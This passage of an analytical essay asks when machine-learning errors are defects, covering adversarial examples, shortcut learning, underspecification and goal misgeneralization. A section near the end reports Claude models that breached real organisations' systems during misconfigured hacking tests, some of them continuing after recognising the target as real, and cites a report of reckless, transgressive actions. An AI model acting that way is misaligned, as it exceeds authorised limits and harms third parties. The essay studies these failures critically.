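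An ideal observer would still answer "panda", so the error isn't a limitation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who published the picture in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), point out that digital images often store only 256 levels for each colour value. They argue that if the classes are well separated, a classifier has no good reason to change its answer because of alterations smaller than one level.

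Adversarial examples are also an extreme form of distribution shift, in which someone selects the new inputs because the model gets them wrong. A classifier with a very low error rate on ordinary photographs can therefore have a very high one on altered copies of them.

### The Potemkin village

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers with excellent test results had not learned the concepts behind the labels. They compared such a classifier to "a Potemkin village", a row of false fronts that looks convincing from the usual road. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) later told the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. Goodfellow thought that image classifiers also often give right answers for the wrong reason.

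The 2014 paper also gave a less dramatic explanation, which is that small changes add up. A simple classifier multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If the picture has *n* numbers, the weights have an average size of *m*, and each number changes by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

ε × *m* × *n*.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If each changes by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score, and the weights average 0.01 in size, the score rises by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the score by only about 0.03, which is why a little random noise does much less harm.

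If the explanation is right, even very simple models should be vulnerable, and they are. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a model that only had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on altered ones that people could still read. They also trained a digit-recognition network on both ordinary and altered examples, which cut its error rate on the kind of alteration they tested from 89.4% to 17.9%. So a better training procedure was feasible, at least for digits, and most of the original network's errors on altered digits were not normal by that standard.

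If the village picture were right, one might expect each network to rely on accidental patterns in its own training set. Philosopher Cameron Buckner recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that researchers did expect this, and were surprised to find that an alteration designed to fool one network often fools others with different designs and different training pictures. The networks also often give the same wrong label, which would be unexpected if each had memorised different accidental patterns.

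### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks agree because the alterations change patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. With two classes, written *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

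E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0,

which means that on average it points towards the right class. It is robustly useful if this average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted alteration to every picture.

Suppose a feature and the label are each always +1 or −1, and they match in 90% of pictures. Their product then averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the permitted alterations can shift the feature by 0.3, the average falls to 0.5 and the feature is still useful. If they can shift it by 3, the average falls to −2.2 and the feature tends to indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training treats both cases alike because its loss depends only on unaltered pictures.

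To test whether real networks use such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained an ordinary classifier, then altered each training picture slightly so that this classifier assigned it to a different class. They relabeled each picture with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new classifier only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled pictures.

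In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they used a fixed rule that gave all the pictures from one class the same wrong label. They repeated both on Restricted ImageNet, which has fewer and broader categories than ImageNet.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
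| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% of the CIFAR-10 pictures right. The fixed-rule result is the stronger evidence, because a classifier that learned from what people can see should do worse than guessing under that rule. If every training picture of a dog had the label "cat", such a classifier would call every dog in the test a cat. The new classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from patterns that the alterations added, and the same patterns must occur in ordinary pictures of the class.

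Ilyas and colleagues also modified the training images so that they contained mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. A classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted attacks fairly well, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data and not only on the training method. Buckner notes that this classifier was less accurate on unaltered images, as one would expect if the missing features had been useful for classification.

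"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concluded that ears or a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature, and that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", since people decide which alterations count as small. If a network's function comes from what training rewarded, a network that uses these features is functioning normally. But "gibbon" is still the wrong label for an altered photograph of a panda. The features predict the label in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can change them without changing the animal.

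### The critics and the replies

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful features. He constructed alterations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network 98.6% of the time but had the intended effect on a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard alterations. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A classifier trained on pictures with standard alterations got 23.7% of ordinary test pictures right, and one trained on pictures with his alterations got 2.5%. The second classifier had learned from the pictures' visible content, so it gave test pictures the label that the rule assigned to their class 75.9% of the time.

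Nakkiran also invented a task with no fragile features to learn. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule still classifies a picture correctly when every pixel changes by 0.9. He trained a network until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, and changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass through the training data gave a robust network. This vulnerability is a defect by almost any reasonable standard, since less training would have avoided it.

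Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing bugs such as overfitting will therefore not get rid of the problem. They also took Nakkiran's result as support, because the alterations that failed to fool other networks were the ones that taught a new classifier nothing useful. That is a fair reading of both experiments, although it defends a weaker claim than the original paper's title suggests.

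Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the experiment was a special case of learning from another model's errors. He trained a network on unaltered pictures, all with wrong labels, and it still did better than expected on the ordinary test set. Engstrom and colleagues explain how this can happen. A fairly accurate model may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A second model trained on this mistake also learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs.

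Ilyas and his colleagues accept that information passes from one model to the other through the wrong labels, but reply that only features that are good for classification could produce this result. If the first network's mistakes had come from accidents of its training set, they would not have helped the second network classify new images. The reply seems sound, but Wallace's experiment makes the original result less surprising, because it shows that wrong labels can carry useful information even when the images are unaltered.

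Gabriel Goh raised a narrower worry in *Robust Feature Leakage*. When the new labels are random, an alteration can push a visible feature slightly towards the new class, so the second classifier may learn a little from visible features. This can't explain the fixed-rule results, because visible features there point to the wrong class.

### Goodman's riddle

The exchange left open whether a classifier ought to use a pattern that predicts labels but that nobody can see. Buckner connects this question with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds after *t*.

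The date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to prefer "green", because someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before *t* or green after it) would need a date to define "green", as "grue before *t* and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is that it is entrenched in our practices. His emeralds, like the roadside detector's rendered pictures, are training data that don't determine which rule to learn.

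The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped which similarities people notice, because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives us some reason to trust the features we notice but no reason to reject the rest, and that Quine himself expected mature sciences to outgrow our everyday sense of similarity. So a network's feature isn't suspect merely because people can't see it. Many birds, for example, have four types of colour receptor and can see real differences in plumage that most people can't.

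### Artefacts

Buckner proposes that some features are **artefacts**, systematic patterns that an instrument produces when it interacts with the world, whereas both sides had tended to assume that a feature is either a real pattern or random noise. A lens flare, the streak or ring that a bright light leaves in a photograph, is an artefact. It carries information about where the light is, but its shape depends on the lens, and nothing in the scene has that shape. A classifier that used flares to recognise sunny days might do very well until someone changed the lens.

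Whether an artefact is a fault depends on the purpose. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding smooth waves, the result overshoots near the jump. Buckner suggests that in a heart recording, the overshoot could help time the beats, but someone who used it to read the heart's voltage when setting a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

Buckner describes several kinds of evidence that would help to show that a feature is an artefact:

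- **A known origin.** Early networks for generating pictures left faint checkerboard patterns in them. Researchers traced the patterns to an interaction between one of the network's settings and the data, and could then reduce them.
- **Dependence on one method.** If networks of many different designs learn the same feature from the same data, it is less likely to be an artefact than if only one design produces it.
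- **Failed interventions.** Buckner used to get migraine auras when he cycled through a certain German forest on sunny days. The auras predicted the forest perfectly, but medicine that removed them would have changed nothing about the trees.

He allows that the last test may be too strict for some sciences, which have to manage without experiments of that kind.

Alterations transfer between networks of different designs, which by the second test is evidence against calling the features in the fixed-rule experiment artefacts. It is weak evidence, because image networks have much of their design in common, and artefacts can be shared too, as flares are by lenses from different makers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) traces the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so that the features overlap and interfere.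 If that is right, much of the vulnerability would be closer to an artefact, because it comes from how networks store information.

A feature can also be a mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one, as Goh (2019) describes in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Buckner would treat such a mixture as an unwanted artefact, because the robust part alone predicts at least as well. Engstrom and colleagues answer that these mixtures can't explain their fixed-rule result, because the alterations would have changed only the useless part, and the new classifier would have learned to connect the useful part with the wrong class.

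### How people respond to altered pictures

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares adversarial examples to perceptual illusions. If the same pictures misled people, the model's errors would look more like normal misperception, though people's errors can also be avoidable.

In a 2019 study that Buckner describes, Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images, many of them nonsense patterns, that researchers had made by several methods, and asked them to choose from a list the label that a computer would give. For most of the images, people picked the computer's label at rates well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture what things look like to people but never learned to distinguish looking like something from appearing to be it. People make this distinction when they see that a cloud looks like a dog but don't take it for one.

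This is weaker evidence that people share the model's error than it may seem, because the participants were predicting a machine's answer. They chose from a list, so even a faint resemblance could decide their choice. The result also doesn't explain the panda example, in which people notice no change.

People also make errors when they have little time. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered pictures in ways that misled people under time pressure, including one of a cat that viewers could take for a dog. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) note that pictures made to fool ordinary networks mislead people only when time is short. The pictures must therefore still contain the information needed to classify them, which people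 recover with a longer look. These human errors would excuse a network's errors only if the network also had to answer quickly. However, a network that processes each picture in one fixed pass may be more like a person who gets a glimpse.

Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that pictures made to fool attack-resistant networks mislead people more easily than pictures made to fool other networks, and extra time may not help. They also list Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) among the researchers who found that altered pictures can fool people.

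#### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues checked this for CIFAR-10. Their best classifier got 93.68% of ordinary test pictures right, and 73.71% when a standard set of attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered pictures that the classifier had got wrong, and afterwards the originals. On average, their accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the altered pictures than on the originals.

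The researchers counted a picture as valid if two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the picture now seemed to show something else. The others no longer showed any clear object.

The classifier's error rate of 26.29% has two parts. Pictures that no longer fit their labels account for 7.27 percentage points, and the other 19.02 points come from pictures that at least some observers could still recognise. Without the first group, the classifier's accuracy would be 79.49%, and the researchers estimate that people would reach 96.46%.

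The exact share of invalid pictures is uncertain because the only judges were three members of the research team. The estimate for people also assumes that they would correctly classify every altered picture that the classifier got right. Nobody designed the alterations to fool people, so these figures don't measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them.

### Robustness by 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues trained many classifiers of different sizes to predict how accuracy under attack would improve with more computation. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, close to their estimate of human accuracy on the same pictures. Reaching that level with the methods of 2024 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then in use. Most of the remaining errors were therefore infeasible to remove with those methods. The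 proofs that robust learning can be hard don't establish whether a much faster method could exist for photographs.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, March 2026) still describes networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision, and offers a geometric explanation. For each class, the paper estimates the dimension of the set of all possible pictures that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. The dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which the pictures in the set vary. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the space of possible pictures has 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of a single class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the measure, but for an ordinary network the set has about 3,060. A set with nearly as many dimensions as the whole space passes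 close to every picture, so a small change is enough to move a picture of a dog into the set for "cat".

In tests on 18 networks, the more robust networks tended to have sets of lower dimension, but even the most robust ones had sets of about 250 dimensions. Most of the pictures sampled from these sets look like random noise to people. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only in samples from the most robust networks, and only for the classes with the lowest dimensions.

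The correlation doesn't prove that high dimension causes the vulnerability. To sample a set, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident. If the noise needs very little adjustment, the samples will stay almost as varied as the noise. A network that is easy to fool will therefore show a high dimension partly because of how the researchers measured dimension.

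In any case, an observer who had to choose one of ten labels for a picture of noise might pick "cat", but would have no grounds for 90% confidence. Salvatore and colleagues found the same problem in CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text instead of fixed labels. CLIP's sets were as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

### Which of these errors are defects

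Some of the invalid pictures no longer show a clear object. Like the silhouettes at dusk, they lack the information needed to identify it. The attack has removed that information, so a wrong answer is a limitation. Other invalid pictures have come to look like something else, and the classifier may not have made an error on these. The original label describes the photograph that the researchers started from, and the altered picture needs a new label.

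The panda and the 1,902 altered pictures in which observers could still recognise the object are different, because they contain enough information for a correct answer. The network is intact, but its answer depends on features that small alterations can change. Those features may be a good choice for a wildlife survey whose photographs nobody tampers with, if they improve accuracy, but they are a poor choice for a system that identifies people's faces. In a test Buckner describes, a pair of patterned glasses made such a system identify a female researcher as a male colleague 88% of the time. Anyone who uses such a system to control a door should expect people to try to fool it, so its reliance on fragile features is a defect there.

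Researchers still disagree about how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from useful patterns and how much from faults like the one in Nakkiran's black and white pictures. It is also unclear which of the useful patterns are artefacts, and this matters even without an attacker. Suppose the road camera's classifier recognised horses in daylight by an invisible pattern that came from the way one model of camera compresses its pictures. Replacing the camera could then ruin the classifier's accuracy, even though the horses had not changed. The operator could check for this by photographing the same horses with both cameras.

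## Training that leaves the intended behaviour open

A classifier that recognised horses by one camera's compression pattern could have the same training loss as one that recognised them by their shape, so something other than the loss has to determine which rule the model learns.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a **shortcut** as a rule that does well on the usual tests but fails when conditions change. These tests use held-out data, which developers pick at random from their collection and keep out of training. The held-out examples have the same accidental patterns as the training examples, so a model that relies on those patterns will pass.

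Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with drawings of stars and moons. In training, every star was in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A network could tell them apart by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, and all three rules would pass a held-out test. The simple network they trained learned to use location. Once location no longer matched the label, it did no better than guessing.

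Most people would call shape the right rule, but nothing in the training pictures favours it. A network's design can rule out some of the alternatives. A convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have learned the location rule, although it might still have learned to count pixels.

A network can learn similar shortcuts from photographs. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails to recognise a cow on a beach. Unlike a cow at dusk, that cow is in plain view. An ideal observer would recognise it, so the error is not a limitation.

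A medical case from the same paper is less clear-cut. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

A network can rank scans well overall by recognising only which hospital they came from. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of scans from two hospitals, and 40% of the scans from one show pneumonia but only 2% of those from the other. It ignores the lungs and gives every scan from the first hospital the same high risk score and every scan from the second the same low one. If we pick one scan with pneumonia and one without at random from the combined set, the one with pneumonia will have the higher score about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital,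 the figure is 50%, no better than chance.

An ideal observer would also use the hospital's identity, just as it would use the name of the site to interpret a silhouette at dusk. The network went wrong by using the hospital's identity in place of the lungs, although the scans showed both. Developers could have discovered this by scoring the network separately on each hospital's existing scans.

A learner can take a shortcut without anything being broken. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. Their noses worked and they solved the maze, so the only mistake was the experimenters' conclusion about rat vision.

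### Training runs that score alike and behave differently

If several rules pass the same test, chance may decide which one a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much difference this makes. They call a pipeline (the data, the network's design and the training procedure) **underspecified** if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. In one experiment they trained the ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images.

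They then gave the classifiers stress tests, which check how a model behaves under conditions or on criteria that the ordinary test leaves out. They did the same with models that use the language model BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to.

| Models | Result on the ordinary test | Result on a stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers | 75.9% correct, give or take 0.11 percentage points | 19.7% correct on pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points |
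| Pronoun models built on BERT | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | A correlation with gender of between 0.26 and 0.51 |

If the 50 classifiers' scores on pixelated pictures follow a bell curve, the best would typically score roughly 25% and the worst roughly 14%. The gender correlation was about twice as strong in some of the pronoun models as in others, although their accuracy was nearly the same.

D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe similar results in medicine. Some of their models detected eye disease in photographs of the retina. When the photographs came from a type of camera not used in training, the models' performance depended on the seed more than the ordinary test would have suggested. The seed also affected how much a model that predicted kidney injury relied on the patient's physiology rather than on signals related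 to how the hospital was run.

These results weaken the defence that a classifier's training data forced it to get only 14% of pixelated pictures right, since another run with the same data, design and training procedure would have reached about 25%. A better classifier was therefore feasible, but the developers had no reason to prefer its seed until they ran the stress test, because the seeds' ordinary scores were too close together. D'Amour and Heller also note that a classifier's result on one kind of damaged picture may be a poor guide to its result on another.

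So whether the weaker classifier is defective depends on whether its specification covers pixelated pictures. D'Amour and Heller warn that even a pipeline without "explicit defects" can produce a model that behaves unexpectedly.

Even if all the runs make the same error, that doesn't show the error was unavoidable, because runs that share their data and design may also share a shortcut. The 50 classifiers lost an average of 56 percentage points on pixelated pictures, and differences between random seeds account for only a few of those points. Comparing seeds can't show how much of the rest is due to detail that the pixelation removed.

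D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the rule that does best in training is wrong where the model is used. The dusk classifier has a structural conflict, so retraining it with new seeds would not help. In an underspecified pipeline, a model with the desired behaviour would do just as well on held-out data, so developers who know what to test for can get that behaviour without losing accuracy on that data.

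### An agent that ran past the coin

The same ambiguity can affect what an agent pursues. An agent is a program that takes a series of actions. In reinforcement learning, developers train it with a reward, a number designed to be high when the agent does what they want.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

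Langosco and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralization**. The agent keeps its skills in the new conditions but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. An agent that pursues the wrong goal may do more harm than one that has stopped functioning, because it can use its skills to achieve that goal.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test, and more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and also tried placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. With that change, the agent learned to find the coin anywhere in the level.

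In the dusk example, by contrast, 5% of the training silhouettes were cows and the classifier still learned to answer "horse" every time, because any change that got the cows right would have got the horses wrong. The game's screen shows where the coin is, so a few unusual levels can favour the intended rule without worsening the agent's results on the others. If adding a few exceptions to the training data corrects an error, this shows that the error came from gaps in training rather than from the input.

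When added training examples don't correct the error, the test is less informative. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner during training. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was visible and the rule sometimes led the agent to the wrong spot. An agent can apparently keep following an easy rule for some time after the training data include cases where the rule fails.

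Another remedy is to let the agent keep learning in the new levels. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained by a special method learned to go for the coin in new levels without receiving any information about rewards there. An agent can learn from new levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but without a reward it can't learn from them which of the two the developers care about. That preference must have come from somewhere else, such as an assumption built into the method.

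#### Whether it failed at one goal or succeeded at another

In every training level, the agent received its reward for touching the coin, which it reached by running to the end. If an agent's function comes from what training selected, these rewards support "get the coin" and "run to the end" equally well. The reward function the developers wrote is unambiguous, since it gives 10 for the coin and nothing for the wall in both the old and new levels. Judged by that reward function, the agent failed in the new levels.

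Saying that the agent succeeded at another goal is a further claim, which Langosco and colleagues propose a way to test. They compare how probable a path is if a goal-directed agent produced it with how probable it is if a device without a goal did. In a small grid world, a path that led neatly to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 for a path from a program that had memorised its moves and got lost. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger settings and depends on which goals one considers likely beforehand.

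Even a goal-directed agent may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent combines an "actor" that chooses moves with a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was next to the end wall, and they did not noticeably depend on whether a coin was in view. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been seeking what the critic rated highly, it should have stopped at the wall, but it ran straight through all 114 times it got there.

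"It wanted to reach the end of the level" is therefore a convenient summary that doesn't exactly fit either part. "Runs right" predicts the agent's movements better. Calling the agent defective requires neither description, only that someone specified the coin as the goal.

Sometimes nobody has specified what the agent should do. In a second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered the agent a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They say this is goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines. If the developers never considered which object it should prefer, the agent has made a choice they might not like, but it has not failed to meet any standard they set.

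### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

The CoinRun agent reliably ran past the coin, but language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing text and using software tools, often fail differently from one attempt to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of these agents' error is consistent and how much varies between attempts. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

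They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the paper's term for the share of the error that comes from variance. The table shows it for three made-up coding agents, using the paper's measure for coding tasks. A program scores 1 for each automatic test it passes and 0 for each it fails, and the correct result is 1 on every test.

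| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Inconsistent share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the same half of the tests on every attempt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test on half of its attempts | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each test on 90% of its attempts | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The third agent has the highest inconsistent share but makes the fewest errors. A rise in this share therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model has got worse, since a model can become more "incoherent" when its consistent errors fall faster than its inconsistent ones.

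Hägele and colleagues found that errors were more inconsistent on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same task. A clearly larger share of the error was inconsistent in the longer attempts, although average scores were similar. Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, but that trend was noisy.

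The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the tasks all had clear targets and the researchers believe the training objectives fitted them well. They also say that consistent error could come to dominate where the objective is wrong. A habit like the CoinRun agent's also stays hidden until a test separates the coin from the end of the level, which ordinary benchmarks aren't designed to do. The commercial models in the study (Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) all date from 2025.

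Knowing whether a model's errors are inconsistent helps in choosing a remedy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging would not help the dusk classifier, because it gives the same answer every time. Averaging is also often impractical for agents, because many actions are hard to undo.

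An error's consistency is limited evidence of whether it is a defect. Language models are designed to choose words partly at random, so an answer that varies isn't a malfunction. An occasional right answer also doesn't prove that the model had enough information, since someone guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. And an error can be consistent within one model but not across training runs. A single ResNet-50 classifier gives the same wrong label whenever it sees the same pixelated picture, but another trained the same way with a different random seed may get that picture right.

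### Three breaches during misconfigured tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each test gave the model a fictional scenario and told it to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests.

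The models may have had too little evidence to know that their targets were real, or they may have had enough and carried on because of a disposition acquired in training. Alternatively, the people who built the test may be to blame. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an incident database, combines two of these explanations when it attributes the breaches to a malfunction of the models due to the misconfigured test. Nothing suggests that any of the models malfunctioned in the strict sense.

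#### What the models could tell

The models began with false information from a source they had reason to trust. Realistic details were not clear evidence against it, because such tests often include them. Later in the runs, signs appeared that the targets were real. The table follows Anthropic's July account, which relied largely on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

| Model | Runs | What its written reasoning stated about the target | What it did |
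|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | That it was real, in all four runs. In two, that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | That its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but that this was a simulation | Continued |
| An internal research model | 1 | That it was simulated, and later that it was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 gave a 2026 date on the system's calendar as one reason for thinking it was in a simulation. This looks like an error under distribution shift. A model's training data end before people start to use it, so in ordinary use it should expect to see dates later than any in the data. Anthropic also thought that a human participant would have realised the exercise had become real from the trouble the model had to go to.

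In September, Anthropic revised its account to say that the environment had given Mythos 5 clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and that its actions were consistent with its knowing this. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company admitted that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. A model's statements about its situation are outputs like any other, and they can be wrong about the process that produced them.

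#### Ambiguity, disposition and set-up

Ambiguous input explains the early part of these runs fairly well, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after identifying the target as real in its reasoning. In two of its runs, some doubt may have remained about whether the real company had agreed to take part.

Doubt about whether the targets were real would not have justified continuing in any case. Suppose that one supposedly sealed test in a thousand is open to the internet, and that a model then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely in an open test as in a sealed one. The probability that its targets are real rises from 0.1% to about 9%. The model is still probably in a simulation, but if breaking into a real system does 100 times as much harm as completing the exercise does good, an ideal observer would stop once the probability of a real target passed about 1%.

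The best evidence for a learned disposition comes from an experiment in the September assessment. Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. If ambiguity about this had been the main cause, reducing it should have made the model stop. However, if the edited record still contained the model's earlier steps, these may have made it more likely to continue.

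Evidence also came from outside these tests. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, had reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that measurements of its internal activity indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. noze reports that the September assessment lists recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could do harm, among the causes of the incidents.

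The disposition resembles the CoinRun agent's habit. If every target a model could reach in its training exercises was permitted, then "attack whatever leads to the hidden text" and "attack only what belongs to the exercise" would have earned the same rewards. The two rules would first lead to different behaviour when the model could reach a real system. This is a conjecture, because Anthropic's July account doesn't trace the behaviour to any part of training.

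The defective test set-up is the least disputed of the three causes. The instructions were false and put no limits on where the models could look, and nobody properly checked the connections before the test. None of the breaches would have happened in a sealed environment. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. The later experiment shows that this judgement was too generous to Mythos 5. Anthropic's stated standard is that a model should recognise a real target and stop without being told to. By that standard, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 each had a defect, because neither met it.

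The number of cases is little evidence of how common the behaviour is. Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, but the models in most of the others may never have come across a real system. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that by September Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January. The four runs of Opus 4.7 don't show that it always continues, because Anthropic reported only incidents that ended in a breach. The research model may have behaved better partly because its scenario was different from the others.

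In a controlled comparison, testers would run all three models in sealed copies of the same scenario. They could vary what the instructions state about the internet and how strong the signs of a real target are, and count how often each model stops.

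## Wrong answers where the model could have abstained

One of the Claude models in Anthropic's tests stopped after identifying its target as real in its written reasoning. A classifier can do something similar if its designers let it return "uncertain" instead of a label. That option weakens the excuse that no better answer was available, because the classifier doesn't have to name either animal at dusk.

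### When abstaining is the better choice

Chow published the standard rule for this choice in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs *c*. Giving the most probable label then has an expected cost of 1 − max P(*y* | *x*). A system should therefore answer, in the form of the rule given by *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), only if

max P(*y* | *x*) > 1 − *c*.

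Suppose abstaining at dusk incurs a loss of 0.1, because someone then has to go and look. The classifier should answer only when its best label has a probability above 0.9.

| Place, and the mix the classifier assumes | Most probable label | Chow's rule | Actual average cost per silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training region, with that region's mix | "Horse" (0.95) | Answer | 0.05 |
| Farm, with the training region's mix | "Horse" (0.95) | Answer | 0.80 |
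| Farm, with the farm's own mix | "Cow" (0.80) | Abstain | 0.10 |

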